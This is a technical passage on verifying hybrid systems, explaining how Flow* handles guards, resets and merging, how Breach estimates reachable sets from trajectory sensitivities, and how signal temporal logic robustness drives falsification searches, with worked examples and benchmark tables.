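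Flow* discards only pieces that provably contain no solution, so stopping the search early loosens the bound but keeps it valid. The search also takes little computation. The standard alternative, branch-and-prune, splits the domain into many small boxes and keeps every box that might contain a solution. With three starting values and time, and a precision of a thousandth of each range, it could produce up to 10¹² boxes. By Chen's formula, the halving search needs about 80 checks per round.

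### Range over-approximation

The contracted domain is still a box, so it can include states outside the guard. For the segment x = 1 + x₀t, the smallest valid box has x₀ from 0.5 to 1 and t from 0.2 to 0.4. At the corner where x₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.2, x is 1.1, which is below the guard's lower bound of 1.2.

Range over-approximation works on the states themselves. It encloses the segment in a shape that is easy to intersect with a guard, computes the intersection, and turns the result back into a Taylor model. One such shape is a polyhedron. Flow* bounds how far the segment extends in each of a chosen set of directions and, if the guard consists of linear inequalities, adds them to these bounds. Another is a zonotope, the shape that results from stretching, turning or shearing a box, possibly one with more dimensions than the system has variables. A Taylor model of order 1 describes exactly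 such a shape, so Flow* only has to move all non-linear terms into the remainder, and converting back is also easy.

With suitable directions, the result can lie entirely inside the guard. However, the enclosing shape may add states that satisfy the guard but that no trajectory reaches, and the intersection cannot remove them. Suppose a point moves along x = t, y = t for one time unit, and the guard is x ≥ 0.9. A box around the whole segment spans 0 to 1 in both x and y. After the intersection, x lies between 0.9 and 1, but y can still be anything from 0 to 1. If Flow* contracts the domain first, only times from 0.9 to 1 remain, and a box around that piece limits both x and y to between 0.9 and 1.

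Flow* therefore contracts the domain first, then encloses the remaining piece and intersects it with the guard. Chen conceded in 2015 that the intersections could be too coarse in some situations, because Flow* checked the guard conditions with standard interval arithmetic, and planned to use stronger constraint solvers.

### Resets

Applying the reset is the easy part of a jump, because a polynomial function of a Taylor model is also a Taylor model. One of Chen's examples is a ball that falls through air from a height between 4.9 and 5.1, with an initial velocity between −0.2 and 0. When the ball hits the floor, the reset leaves its height unchanged and replaces the velocity v with −0.8v. Flow* multiplies both the polynomial and the remainder interval for v by −0.8, so a remainder of ±0.1 would become ±0.08.

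When a reset is not a polynomial, the 2012 paper approximates it with a Taylor polynomial and adds a bound on the error to the remainder. Flow* also accepts uncertain resets, such as x′ := 1 − x + [−0.05, 0.002], where the interval allows for a small unknown error at the moment of switching.

### Merging many segments into one set

A single event in the model usually spans several segments. If gravity is 9.8, the balls in Chen's example first reach the floor at times between about 1.06 and 1.11, depending on their starting height and speed. With time steps of 0.02, three consecutive segments contain states at floor level, and each produces a separate starting set in the next mode. If every jump turned each set into three, ten jumps would turn one set into 59,049.

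To avoid this, Flow* merges the pieces that belong to the same jump into one set. A union of Taylor models is not generally a Taylor model either, so the merged set must be larger than the pieces together. How much larger depends on its shape. For example, if ten squares with sides of 0.1 are lined up corner to corner along a diagonal, the smallest upright box around them has ten times their combined area, while the smallest rectangle turned by 45 degrees has only twice their combined area.

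Flow* lets the user choose between an upright box and a parallelotope, a box whose faces may slant. A parallelotope in n dimensions has n pairs of parallel faces, so Flow* must choose n directions. The candidates are the coordinate axes, the diagonals between each pair of axes, and any directions the user supplies. Flow* picks them one at a time, preferring directions close to perpendicular to those already chosen, since sharp corners waste space. It breaks ties by taking the direction in which the pieces are narrowest.

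Including a direction that points towards the bad set is particularly useful because the merged set then extends no farther in that direction than the farthest piece does, apart from errors in computing the bounds. Other useful directions come from the guard and the invariant.

Chen also tried choosing the shape by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of sample points is most spread out. On a three-variable example, this method took nearly seven seconds and gave a box that was too loose in some directions, because the pieces had no clear orientation in two of the three coordinate planes. Choosing a parallelotope from nine candidate directions took less than a second.

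Besides adding volume, merging breaks the link to the original starting values, because the merged set is a new Taylor model of order 1 with fresh variables. If the enclosure later overlaps the bad set, the polynomial cannot be used to identify which starting values are responsible. Flow* does record the sequence of modes and the time intervals in which the jumps happen, and Chen suggests using these to look for counterexamples.

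*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) proposes a newer set representation meant to avoid the loss. It has its own operations for intersection and union and can describe non-convex sets spread over several modes. The paper argues that existing representations either become loose under strongly non-linear maps or grow exponentially after jumps.

### Insulin control and the comparison with Ariadne

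In 2012, Chen and colleagues tested their prototype on 14 models, nine of which involved jumps. The most demanding were the two insulin-dosing schemes. Both use the same equations for glucose and insulin, and both include a meal whose glucose inflow rises for 30 minutes, falls until minute 120 and then stops. The scheme with nine modes has three dosing rules, for low, medium and high glucose, and each can apply in any of the three phases of the meal. The dose changes continuously from one rule to the next. The scheme with six modes has two rules, and at the threshold between them the dose rises abruptly from about 2.3 to 16.7.

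The initial set covered glucose levels within 2 units of the patient's basal level, and the aim was to find upper and lower limits for glucose over the 360 minutes. The prototype completed both enclosures, in 36 and 30 minutes. In a plot of the results, the team pointed out a place where intersecting the guard with a plain box would have given a much larger set than their method did.

They ran the same models on Ariadne, which they thought was perhaps the only other available tool that handled non-linear hybrid systems robustly. Ariadne also uses Taylor models but divides the state space into rectangular cells and marks those that the flowpipes touch. The table shows the nine models with jumps. The degree is the highest power in the differential equations, so degree 1 means linear.

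| Model | Variables | Degree | Prototype, total | Prototype, intersections only | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 2 | 1 | 9 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| Bouncing ball, no drag | 4 | 1 | 0.8 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Bouncing ball, constant drag | 4 | 1 | 2 s | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Bouncing ball, velocity-dependent drag | 4 | 2 | 8 s | 2 s | failed |
| Van der Pol oscillator with switching | 3 | 3 | 71 s | 37 s | failed |
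| Insulin, nine modes | 4 | 2 | 2,138 s | 663 s | failed |
| Insulin, six modes | 4 | 2 | 1,804 s | 443 s | failed |
| Vehicle with three control modes | 6 | 4 | 85 s | 40 s | failed |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 12 | 2 | 27 s | 8 s | failed |

Ariadne finished the three models with linear equations faster than the prototype did, but failed on all six with non-linear equations. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to too many subdivisions of the state space. Overall, Ariadne finished six of the 15 runs, which covered 14 models, one of them run twice over different time spans. Chen and colleagues write that Ariadne was notably faster whenever it finished, but their figures show that it took 52 seconds on a predator–prey model without jumps, compared with 14 for the prototype.

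The prototype failed only on the Watt governor, which has no jumps. Guard intersections took between a quarter and just over half of the prototype's running time on the models in the table. The vehicle model was chosen to test guard intersection, because many segments meet a guard in each of its modes and any imprecision at a jump would grow in the following steps.

### The navigation benchmarks

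In 2013, Chen and colleagues tested the finished tool on models of a vessel moving through a fluid. They adapted the models from well-known linear benchmarks by adding a drag force proportional to the cube of the velocity. Each model has four variables, the vessel's two coordinates and two velocities. The vessel moves across a plane divided into cells, and its equations of motion change when it passes from one cell to another. Each run covered 30 time units and allowed up to eight jumps in the models with seven modes and up to ten in those with 14. Flow* proved the safety property in every case.

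| Benchmark | Modes | Fixed step and order | Adaptive steps | Adaptive orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAV04 | 7 | 138 s | 57 s | 32 s |
| NAV05 | 7 | 168 s | 69 s | 38 s |
| NAV06 | 7 | 162 s | 70 s | 40 s |
| NAV07 | 14 | 567 s | 117 s | 61 s |
| NAV08 | 14 | 545 s | 122 s | 60 s |
| NAV09 | 14 | 222 s | 117 s | 47 s |

Adaptive orders gave the shortest time on every benchmark and cut the NAV07 run from 567 to 61 seconds. Chen and colleagues observed that adaptive orders seemed to speed up the guard intersections in particular. But part of the gain came from longer steps. The fixed run of NAV07 used steps of 0.01 and the adaptive-order run used steps of 0.05, so Flow* had a fifth as many segments to compute and compare with guards over the same time horizon. On NAV09 the step only doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02, yet the run became almost five times as fast, so longer steps probably don't explain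 the whole gain.

The team also made versions of the insulin models with a delay between mode changes. This added a variable but roughly halved the running times. With fixed settings, the nine-mode model took 852 seconds instead of 1,655. The paper gives no reason, but a delay prevents the controller from switching rapidly back and forth, which would leave fewer jumps to follow.

### Later tests and successors

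Chen's thesis compared Flow* with dReach, a tool that generates a formula for a constraint solver to check whether a path with a given number of jumps can reach the bad set. Flow* proved safety on all 11 hybrid models, and dReach did so on four. dReach was faster on three of those four, including an insulin model on which it took 1.1 seconds and Flow* took 64. On a seven-variable aircraft model, Flow* took 6.9 seconds and dReach took 278. Chen concluded that dReach works better with moderate equations or tiny initial sets, while Flow* works better with difficult equations and larger initial sets. Chen also concluded that many jumps can slow both tools down.

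These timings are dated, but the method is still in use. *ARCH-COMP18 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Immler and colleagues), a report on a friendly competition between verification tools, describes the same sequence in Flow*: contraction, range over-approximation, then merging into a box or parallelotope. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents a new Python tool that handles guards and jumps by the method in Chen's thesis, and demonstrates it on Chen's bouncing ball. JuliaReach, another tool based on Taylor models, uses a separate library of set representations for jumps.

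The competition has since added a harder test of switching, a predator–prey model with a non-linear guard that trajectories can touch tangentially. The *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020) introduced this model and lists Flow* among six participants. When a crossing is tangential, more segments meet the guard. For example, if x = c + t, with c between 0 and 0.01, the trajectories cross the guard x = 0 within 0.01 time units of one another. If x = c − t², they meet it over 0.2 time units. A slight shift in c can also decide whether a trajectory reaches the guard, which makes spurious jumps more likely. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) still lists a tangential crossing as one of its three hybrid benchmarks. Six tools took part that year, including Ariadne but not Flow*.

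## How Breach estimates reachable sets from simulations

Breach simulates individual trajectories, so it never has to intersect a set with a guard or merge the pieces of a flowpipe. The difficulty is estimating where the trajectories it did not simulate would go. To do this, Breach computes each simulated trajectory's derivative with respect to its starting point and parameters, and extrapolates from it to nearby trajectories.

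### The sensitivity matrix

Let p be a vector that lists every uncertain quantity in the model, initial values as well as parameters, and let ξₚ(t) be the state at time t of the trajectory that p determines. The sensitivity matrix is

S(t) = ∂ξₚ(t)/∂p.

The sensitivity matrix has a row for each state variable and a column for each uncertain quantity. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the value of variable i at time t changes with quantity j.

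The matrix obeys a differential equation of its own. The trajectory satisfies dξ/dt = f(q, ξ, p). Differentiating the left side with respect to p and exchanging the order of the two derivatives gives dS/dt. On the right side, p acts both directly and through the state, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dS/dt = (∂f/∂x)·S + ∂f/∂p.

Both derivatives of f are evaluated at the current point of the trajectory. At time 0, the column for a variable's initial value has a 1 in that variable's row and zeros elsewhere. The column for a parameter is all zeros, because the parameter has not yet affected the state.

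This equation is linear in S even when f is non-linear, so a solver can integrate it alongside the trajectory. For the quadrotor, with initial speed and thrust uncertain, the solver integrates 6 equations for the state and 12 for the matrix. Hiskens and Pai (2000) worked out much of the theory that Breach uses in *Trajectory Sensitivity Analysis of Hybrid Systems*. They point out that an implicit solver already has to factorise a large matrix at each step, and that the sensitivity equations can reuse the factors with little extra computation.

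Breach uses CVODES, a solver from the SUNDIALS library, for numerical integration. CVODES controls its errors but does not bound them. According to SUNDIALS's *Mathematical Considerations*, the solver estimates the error of each step from the difference between a predicted and a corrected value, and repeats the step with a shorter length if the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance.

In the running example, dx/dt = 1 + x², the only uncertain quantity is x(0), and the matrix is a single number:

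dS/dt = 2x·S, with S(0) = 1.

Starting from x(0) = 0.25, the solver reaches x = 0.3593 and S = 1.0627 at time 0.1, so a trajectory that starts 0.01 higher ends about 0.0106 higher.

### From one trajectory to a whole box

For a vector p′ close to p, the first-order Taylor approximation is

ξₚ′(t) ≈ ξₚ(t) + S(t)(p′ − p).

Applying it to every p′ in a box P around p gives the estimate of the reachable set:

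R̂(P) = {ξₚ(t) + S(t)(p′ − p) : p′ ∈ P}.

The estimated set is the original box, stretched, turned or sheared by the sensitivity matrix S and centred on the simulated state. If the box extends by εⱼ on either side of p in each quantity j, the estimate for variable i extends by |Sᵢ₁|ε₁ + |Sᵢ₂|ε₂ + … on either side of the simulated value. In 2007, Donzé and Maler used only the norm of the matrix, which gives a tube equally wide in every direction. The transformed box, which Donzé and colleagues used in 2009, also shows how the variables depend on one another.

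In the example, the box is the interval [0, 0.5], which extends 0.25 on either side of its centre. Since 0.25 × 1.0627 = 0.2657, the estimate at time 0.1 is [0.0937, 0.6250], while the true reachable set is [0.1003, 0.6320]. Both ends of the estimate are too low because the final state, plotted against x(0), curves upwards, so the tangent at the centre lies below the curve on both sides. The estimate therefore includes states below 0.1003 that no trajectory reaches and omits the reachable states above 0.6250.

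This estimate misses the bad set x ≥ 0.63. Random testing would probably miss it too, because only starting values above 0.4982 lead to a violation, and these make up less than 0.4% of the initial interval.

The formula estimates the reachable set at a single moment. To cover a span of time, Breach interpolates between estimates made at different moments, which adds an error that depends on the time between them.

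### When the estimate is exact and how the error shrinks

The estimate leaves out the second-order and higher terms of the Taylor series, so it is exact when those terms are zero. They are zero for affine equations, dx/dt = A(t)x + b(t), if only the initial state is uncertain. Subtracting one trajectory from another cancels b(t), so the difference satisfies the same linear equation as S. The difference at time t is therefore exactly S(t) times the initial difference.

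Donzé and Maler demonstrated this on an affine system with 50 variables, two of which had uncertain initial values. When the danger threshold for the first variable was 2.6, one trajectory was enough to prove safety, ignoring numerical error. When the threshold was 2.5, the algorithm returned "uncertain" after 25 trajectories at a precision of 0.1. At a precision of 0.01, it found a violation after 63 trajectories.

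When parameters are uncertain, the estimate is exact only if f is affine in the state and the uncertain parameters taken together. Donzé, Clermont and colleagues, in *Parameter Synthesis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, state that it is exact for dx/dt = A(t, p)x + b(t, p), where the coefficients may depend on the parameters. That claim is too broad. The equation dx/dt = −px has this form, but with x(0) = 1 and p between 0 and 2, the true reachable set at time 1 runs from 0.135 to 1, while the estimate from p = 1 runs from 0 to 0.736.

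For non-linear equations, the largest neglected term is normally half the second derivative times the square of the distance from the centre, so halving the box cuts the error to about a quarter. In the example, splitting the interval in two and simulating from 0.125 and 0.375 gives the estimates [0.0987, 0.3577] and [0.3576, 0.6302]. The error at the upper end falls from 0.0070 to 0.0018, and the second estimate now overlaps the bad set x ≥ 0.63. A third simulation, from x(0) = 0.5, reaches 0.6320, which confirms that the system can enter the bad set.

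Donzé and colleagues proved that the distance between the estimate and the true set is at most a constant K times the square of the box's diameter. The proof does not give a value for K, which can grow quickly with time. If the example runs until time 1 instead of 0.1, the single simulation from 0.25 gives an upper end of 5.26, while the true value is 9.30.

Donzé and Maler saw an advantage over tools that compute reachable sets step by step, because their method does not accumulate overestimates from one step to the next. For two example electronic oscillators, they aimed to show that trajectories return to the set they started from. In one, a voltage-controlled oscillator, neighbouring trajectories barely converge, so a step-by-step enclosure may be too wide after one period to prove this. They sampled initial states at a spacing of 0.001 and concluded that the sets were invariant because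 the square of the spacing was negligible. They conceded that this was not a formal proof, since the constant multiplying that square was unknown.

A bound on the second derivative would supply the missing constant. In the example, one can calculate from a formula for the solutions that the second derivative of the final state with respect to x(0) never exceeds 0.237. The single simulation is then off by at most 0.0075, so the upper end of the reachable set is at most 0.6326. In *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity*, Meyer and Arcak (2019) use interval arithmetic to obtain such bounds without a solution formula, and so get a true enclosure from sampled sensitivities.

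### Comparing estimates from two centres

Without K, Breach needs another way to decide whether a box is small enough. It splits the box P, simulates from the centre pⱼ of each sub-box Pⱼ, and compares two estimates for the same sub-box, one extrapolated from the old centre p and one from the new centre pⱼ. If they nearly agree, the extrapolation was probably good. Donzé and colleagues proved that the distance between the two estimates is at most

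Err(P, Pⱼ) = ‖ξₚⱼ(t) − ξ̂ₚⱼ(t)‖ + ‖Sₚⱼ(t) − Sₚ(t)‖·‖Pⱼ‖,

where ξ̂ₚⱼ(t) is the state that the old centre predicts for the new one, and ‖Pⱼ‖ is the diameter of the sub-box. The first term measures how wrong that prediction was. The second measures how much the sensitivity has changed between the centres, scaled by the size of the sub-box. If Err exceeds a tolerance chosen by the user, Breach treats the sub-box as uncertain and splits it further, down to a minimum size.

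For the upper half of the example, the estimate from the old centre at 0.25 puts the endpoint of the trajectory from 0.375 at 0.4922. The trajectory actually reaches 0.4939, so the first term is 0.0017. The sensitivities at the two points are 1.0627 and 1.0906, and multiplying their difference by the sub-box's diameter of 0.25 gives the second term, 0.0070. Err is the sum of the two terms, 0.0087, so the sub-box passes if the tolerance is 0.01.

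The result can then depend on which of the two estimates Breach compares with the bad set. In the text of the biology paper, Donzé and colleagues use the estimate from the new centre, but their pseudocode uses the one from the old centre. With the bad set x ≥ 0.63, the estimate from the new centre has an upper end of 0.6302 and overlaps the bad set, while the estimate from the old centre still ends at 0.6250 and does not.

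Even with the new centre, passing the test does not prove that a sub-box is safe. Suppose the bad set is x ≥ 0.631. The sub-box passes the test and its estimate ends at 0.6302, so Breach classifies it as safe, although the true set extends to 0.6320. A tolerance of 0.005 would have forced another split, raising the upper end to 0.6316 and revealing the violation. But a user who does not know the true set cannot tell that a tolerance of 0.01 was too lenient.

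A stricter tolerance does not always help, because Err depends only on what happens at the centres. In the system dx/dt = sin²(4πp), with x(0) = 0 and p between 0 and 1, both x and its sensitivity to p stay at 0 at p = 0.5 and at the two new centres, 0.25 and 0.75. Err is therefore exactly 0, so both halves pass at any tolerance, and the estimate for each half is the single point x = 0. Yet at p = 0.125, x reaches 1 by time 1. Few engineering models align so exactly with the sampling grid, and agreement between centres is usually good evidence that the estimate is accurate, but Breach can still miss a narrow range of bad parameter values between the centres.

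### The estimate beside the enclosure

Flow* used order-4 Taylor models to compute an enclosure for the same equation, with an upper end of about 0.636. The table compares this enclosure with the two estimates for four possible bad sets.

| Bad set | True answer | One simulation, upper end 0.6250 | Two simulations, upper end 0.6302 | Flow*, upper end about 0.636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.63 | Unsafe | Wrongly indicates safety | Reveals the danger | No proof of safety |
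| x ≥ 0.631 | Unsafe | Wrongly indicates safety | Wrongly indicates safety | No proof of safety |
| x ≥ 0.634 | Safe | Correctly indicates safety | Correctly indicates safety | False alarm |
| x ≥ 0.64 | Safe | Correctly indicates safety | Correctly indicates safety | Proof of safety |

The estimate from two simulations is closer than the enclosure to the true value of 0.6320, but it lies on the wrong side of that value. The enclosure cannot distinguish the second row from the third because it overlaps the bad set in both, although only one of the systems is unsafe. A higher order would remove the false alarm. More simulations would correct the estimates, but the output does not show that the second row is the one that needs them.

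### Switches and the jump in the sensitivity matrix

To follow a trajectory through a switch, Breach has to find the moment at which a guard function g reaches zero. In the algorithm of Donzé and colleagues, the solver integrates one step with the mode fixed and checks whether g changes sign. If it does, the solver locates the first zero by bisection, ends the step there, and continues with the equation of the new mode. Any program can check the sign only at finitely many moments, so it may miss a guard that the trajectory crosses and recrosses between two checks.

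The 2009 model has no resets, so the state is continuous at a switch, but the sensitivity matrix usually jumps. Suppose a point moves at speed 1 until it reaches x = 1 and at speed 3 after that. A second point that starts 0.1 ahead speeds up 0.1 time units earlier, so it is 0.3 ahead when the first point reaches x = 1. The sensitivity to the starting position therefore jumps from 1 to 3.

In general, let f₁ and f₂ be the right-hand sides of the differential equations before and after the switch, and let δx be the gap between a neighbour and the simulated trajectory just before it. To first order, the neighbour reaches the guard later by

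δt = −(∇g·δx)/(∇g·f₁),

where ∇g is the gradient of the guard function, and a negative δt means that the neighbour arrives earlier. If it arrives later, it follows f₁ during this interval while the simulated trajectory already follows f₂, so the gap changes by (f₁ − f₂)δt. An early arrival leads to the same expression. Inserting δt and applying the result to every column of the matrix gives the jump at the switching time τ:

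S(τ⁺) = S(τ⁻) + (f₂ − f₁)·(∇g·S(τ⁻))/(∇g·f₁).

The 2009 paper's formula for the jump is correct, but it labels the fraction as the derivative of the switching time, and that derivative has the opposite sign. If f₁ and f₂ agree at the guard, the matrix does not jump. In the quadrotor, the thrust generally changes abruptly when the supervisor switches to GoUp, so the matrix jumps.

Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, derive a general version that includes resets. With guards and resets that do not depend on time, it multiplies S(τ⁻) by

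DR + (f₂ − DR·f₁)·∇g/(∇g·f₁),

where DR is the derivative of the reset. It is tempting to use DR alone, but that leaves out the differences in timing. Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of balls that fall onto a slope and then slide along it. The reset changes only the velocities, so DR alone predicts that the balls are still spread out at right angles to the slope, when in fact they all lie on it.

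The new matrix describes a neighbour correctly only once the neighbour has switched too. For example, the point that speeds up at x = 1 might start anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, with the simulation starting from 0. At time 0.95, the simulated point has not yet switched, and the estimate is [0.85, 1.05]. The point that started at 0.1 has already switched and is at 1.15. Just before the simulated point switches, the upper end of the estimate is too low by the width of the box, so halving the box halves the error instead of quartering it.

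Hiskens and Pai observed the same effect in a two-variable system when they changed the slope of a switching line from 2.75 to 3. The extrapolated trajectory matched the true one closely on the smooth stretches, but diverged from it between the times when the original and altered trajectories switched. They describe a correction for these intervals. They also raised the fraction of speed that a bouncing ball keeps at each bounce from 0.8 to 0.81. The extrapolation was excellent until about 5.5 seconds, but then failed completely because the bounces were so close together that the original ball bounced again before the altered one had made the previous bounce.

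### Grazing and sliding

The jump formula divides by ∇g·f₁, the speed at which the trajectory approaches the guard. Donzé and colleagues therefore assume that at every switch

(∇g·f₁)(∇g·f₂) > 0.

This means the trajectory reaches the guard at non-zero speed under the old equation and leaves it on the other side under the new one. They write that the condition holds for many real physical systems and that one can often check it for all possible states of a model.

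The assumption excludes grazing, where a trajectory touches the guard tangentially. The curve x = c − t² from the previous section falls to 0 at time √c, whose derivative with respect to c is 1/(2√c). This derivative is 5 at c = 0.01 and 50 at c = 0.0001, and grows without limit as c approaches 0. The assumption also excludes sliding, where the new equation immediately pushes the trajectory back to the guard. For example, if x rises at rate 1 below zero and falls at rate 1 above it, a trajectory that reaches zero stays there, and neither mode's equation describes it.

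Donzé and Maler considered the assumption reasonable because the starting points that lead to a tangential crossing very likely have zero measure, so a simulation will almost never hit one exactly, but a box can easily contain one. *Sensitivity Analysis of Hybrid Systems* shows that sensitivities do not exist at parameter values where the sequence of switches changes. Trajectories on either side of such a value pass through different modes, and a matrix computed at the centre of the box describes only the trajectories that switch in the same order as the central one. In the quadrotor model, this could happen if the proximity warning came on only above a certain initial speed.

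Breach often detects such a box when it compares the centres. If the old and new centres lie on opposite sides of the critical value, their states or sensitivities will usually differ by more than the tolerance, and Breach splits the box again. If all the centres lie on the same side, Breach may accept the box. Flow* does not need the assumption, because at a guard it follows both the trajectories that jump and those that stay in the mode.

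## Temporal-logic requirements and the search for violations in Breach

A bad set is enough to express that a quadrotor must never hit a hill, but many requirements also involve time. For example, a car may have to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Breach users write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. Breach calculates the margin by which a simulated trajectory satisfies the requirement and searches for inputs that make the margin negative.

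### Writing requirements in STL

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the standard test problems of the ARCH competition for falsification tools. Two of them, AT1 and AT6a, are requirements on a car with an automatic transmission. With v for the car's speed and ω for its engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), they are

AT1: □[0,20] (v < 120)

AT6a: □[0,30] (ω < 3000) → □[0,4] (v < 35).

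The box means "always", and the numbers after it give the time span in seconds. AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Under AT6a, if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A car whose engine reaches 3,000 rpm during those 30 seconds satisfies AT6a however fast it goes.

An STL formula consists of predicates, such as v < 120, combined with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and the temporal operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). Each temporal operator's time span is measured from the moment at which the operator is evaluated, so operators can be nested. For example, □[0,30] (A → ◇[0,2] R) requires a response R within the next two seconds whenever A holds during the first 30 seconds. Flow* proves bounded-time safety, which is the special case in which the formula requires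 the state to always be outside the bad set.

### Robustness and how to calculate it

Robustness is a number whose sign shows whether a trajectory satisfies a formula and whose size shows by what margin. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) defines it by rules equivalent to the following, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
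|---|---|
| x < c | c − x(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

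An implication φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).

The next table gives the first four seconds of an invented drive.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 0 | 14 | 25 | 32 | 36 |
| Engine speed ω | 800 | 2,400 | 2,900 | 3,500 | 3,100 |
| 35 − v | 35 | 21 | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 3,000 − ω | 2,200 | 600 | 100 | −500 | −100 |

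The robustness of □[0,4] (v < 35) is the minimum of the third row, −1, so the drive violates this formula by 1. The robustness of ◇[0,4] (v ≥ 30) is the maximum of v − 30, which is 6.

"Until" combines both operations. Take the requirement that the engine speed stay below 3,000 rpm until the car reaches a speed of 20, within four seconds. At second 2, the car's speed is 5 above its target and the engine speed has stayed at least 100 rpm below its limit, so the value is the smaller number, 5. By second 3, the engine speed has exceeded its limit by 500 rpm, so the value is −500. The highest value occurs between these two samples. If straight lines join the samples, both margins are about 6.1 at 2.16 seconds, so the robustness is about 6.1.

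Suppose that the engine speed never exceeds 3,500 rpm in the rest of the 30 seconds. The engine-speed half of AT6a has robustness −500, which becomes 500 because the implication negates its left side. The speed half has robustness −1. The robustness of AT6a is the larger of 500 and −1, so the drive satisfies the requirement by a wide margin.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated the competition's car model against AT1. With full throttle throughout and no braking, the car's speed peaks at 120.2 in the first 20 seconds, which violates AT1 with a robustness of about −0.2. In another run, the throttle setting is full at the first three of seven evenly spaced points over 50 seconds and zero at the rest. The speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, and robustness is about 0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards,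 when AT1 no longer applies.

Donzé and his co-authors proved that positive robustness implies satisfaction and negative robustness implies violation. A robustness of exactly zero establishes neither. They also proved that if a trajectory has robustness 0.4, any other trajectory that differs from it by less than 0.4 at every moment also satisfies the formula. The same reasoning applies to violations, so numerical error can reverse the result only if it is at least as large as the magnitude of the robustness.

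Robustness can be smaller than the true margin. The formula (x ≥ 0) ∨ (x < 0) is true for every x, but its robustness at x = 0.1 is 0.1.

### Fast monitoring

A search for violations may need thousands of robustness values. Breach computes each one by working outwards from the innermost parts of the formula. For AT6a, it turns the speed signal into 35 − v and the engine-speed signal into 3,000 − ω, takes the minimum of each over its time span, and then combines the two. It computes the robustness of each part of a formula at every moment, because an outer temporal operator may need all the values.

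"Always" and "eventually" would be the slow operators to evaluate, because they need a minimum or maximum over a window that slides along the signal. Searching the whole window again at every moment takes time proportional to the signal's length multiplied by the window's length. Donzé and colleagues instead adapted an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that keeps a list of candidates for the maximum. Suppose the list contains 7, 5 and 2, and the next sample is 6. The algorithm deletes the 5 and the 2, which can never become the maximum because the 6 is larger and stays in the window longer. When the 7 leaves the window, the 6 takes its place unless a larger sample has arrived. Each sample enters and leaves the list only once, so the total work does not depend on the window's length. Since Breach joins samples by straight lines, it also checks the values at the two ends of the window.

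For "until", they proved that a formula with a time span has the same robustness as a combination of simpler ones:

φ U[a,b] ψ = ◇[a,b] ψ ∧ □[0,a] (φ U ψ).

The U on the right has no time limit, and Breach can compute it in a single pass from the end of the signal to the beginning.

For a given formula, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. On signals with 100,000 samples, Breach took about 0.02 seconds for an "eventually" formula and 0.23 seconds for an "until" formula. S-TaLiRo, a rival falsification tool, took 17 to 27 seconds for "eventually" and about 490 seconds for "until". S-TaLiRo was faster only on "eventually" formulas with very short signals, where both tools needed a few milliseconds at most.

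Nesting many operators can take a lot of computation, because each level can add sample points. In tests with random formulas nested 20 levels deep, the robustness signal sometimes had more than 10,000 times as many points as the input. The team considered such formulas unlikely in practice, because people find deeply nested temporal operators hard to understand.

### Searching for a violation

Robustness is negative when a trajectory violates the formula, so a falsification tool can search for a violating input or parameter value by trying to minimize the robustness.

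An input such as the throttle position over 50 seconds could take infinitely many shapes, so the user first describes it by a few numbers. The car tests by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used seven throttle settings and three brake settings at evenly spaced times, with interpolation in between. Each candidate input is a list of ten numbers, with throttle values between 0 and 100 and brake values between 0 and 325.

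The search then runs in a loop, which *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives as a short algorithm. An optimiser proposes a candidate, the tool simulates the system with it and computes the robustness, and the optimiser uses all the results so far to propose the next candidate. The loop stops when the robustness falls below zero or after a fixed number of simulations.

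A car that peaks at 60 and one that peaks at 119 both satisfy AT1, so a yes-or-no check cannot distinguish them. Their robustness values are 60 and 1, so the optimiser can build on the second input, which is closer to a violation. The minima and maxima in the rules give robustness kinks and many local minima, and the system may be a black box with no equations available. Falsification tools therefore mostly use optimisers that need no derivatives. A common one is CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a normal distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it towards the best results.

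A failed search, like any finite set of simulations, does not prove safety, and it can be weak evidence for it. In the 2026 competition, random testing on AT1 ran ten trials of 1,500 simulations each and found no violation, although flooring the accelerator is enough to cause one. Full throttle takes the car only just past 120, so a violating input needs nearly full throttle and almost no braking for most of the 20 seconds, and random inputs rarely meet both conditions for that long.

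The form of the input signal also limits what a search can find. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing found a violation in only one of ten trials when entrants could choose the form of the input signal. It found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average, when the rules prescribed an input that stays constant for at least five seconds at a time.

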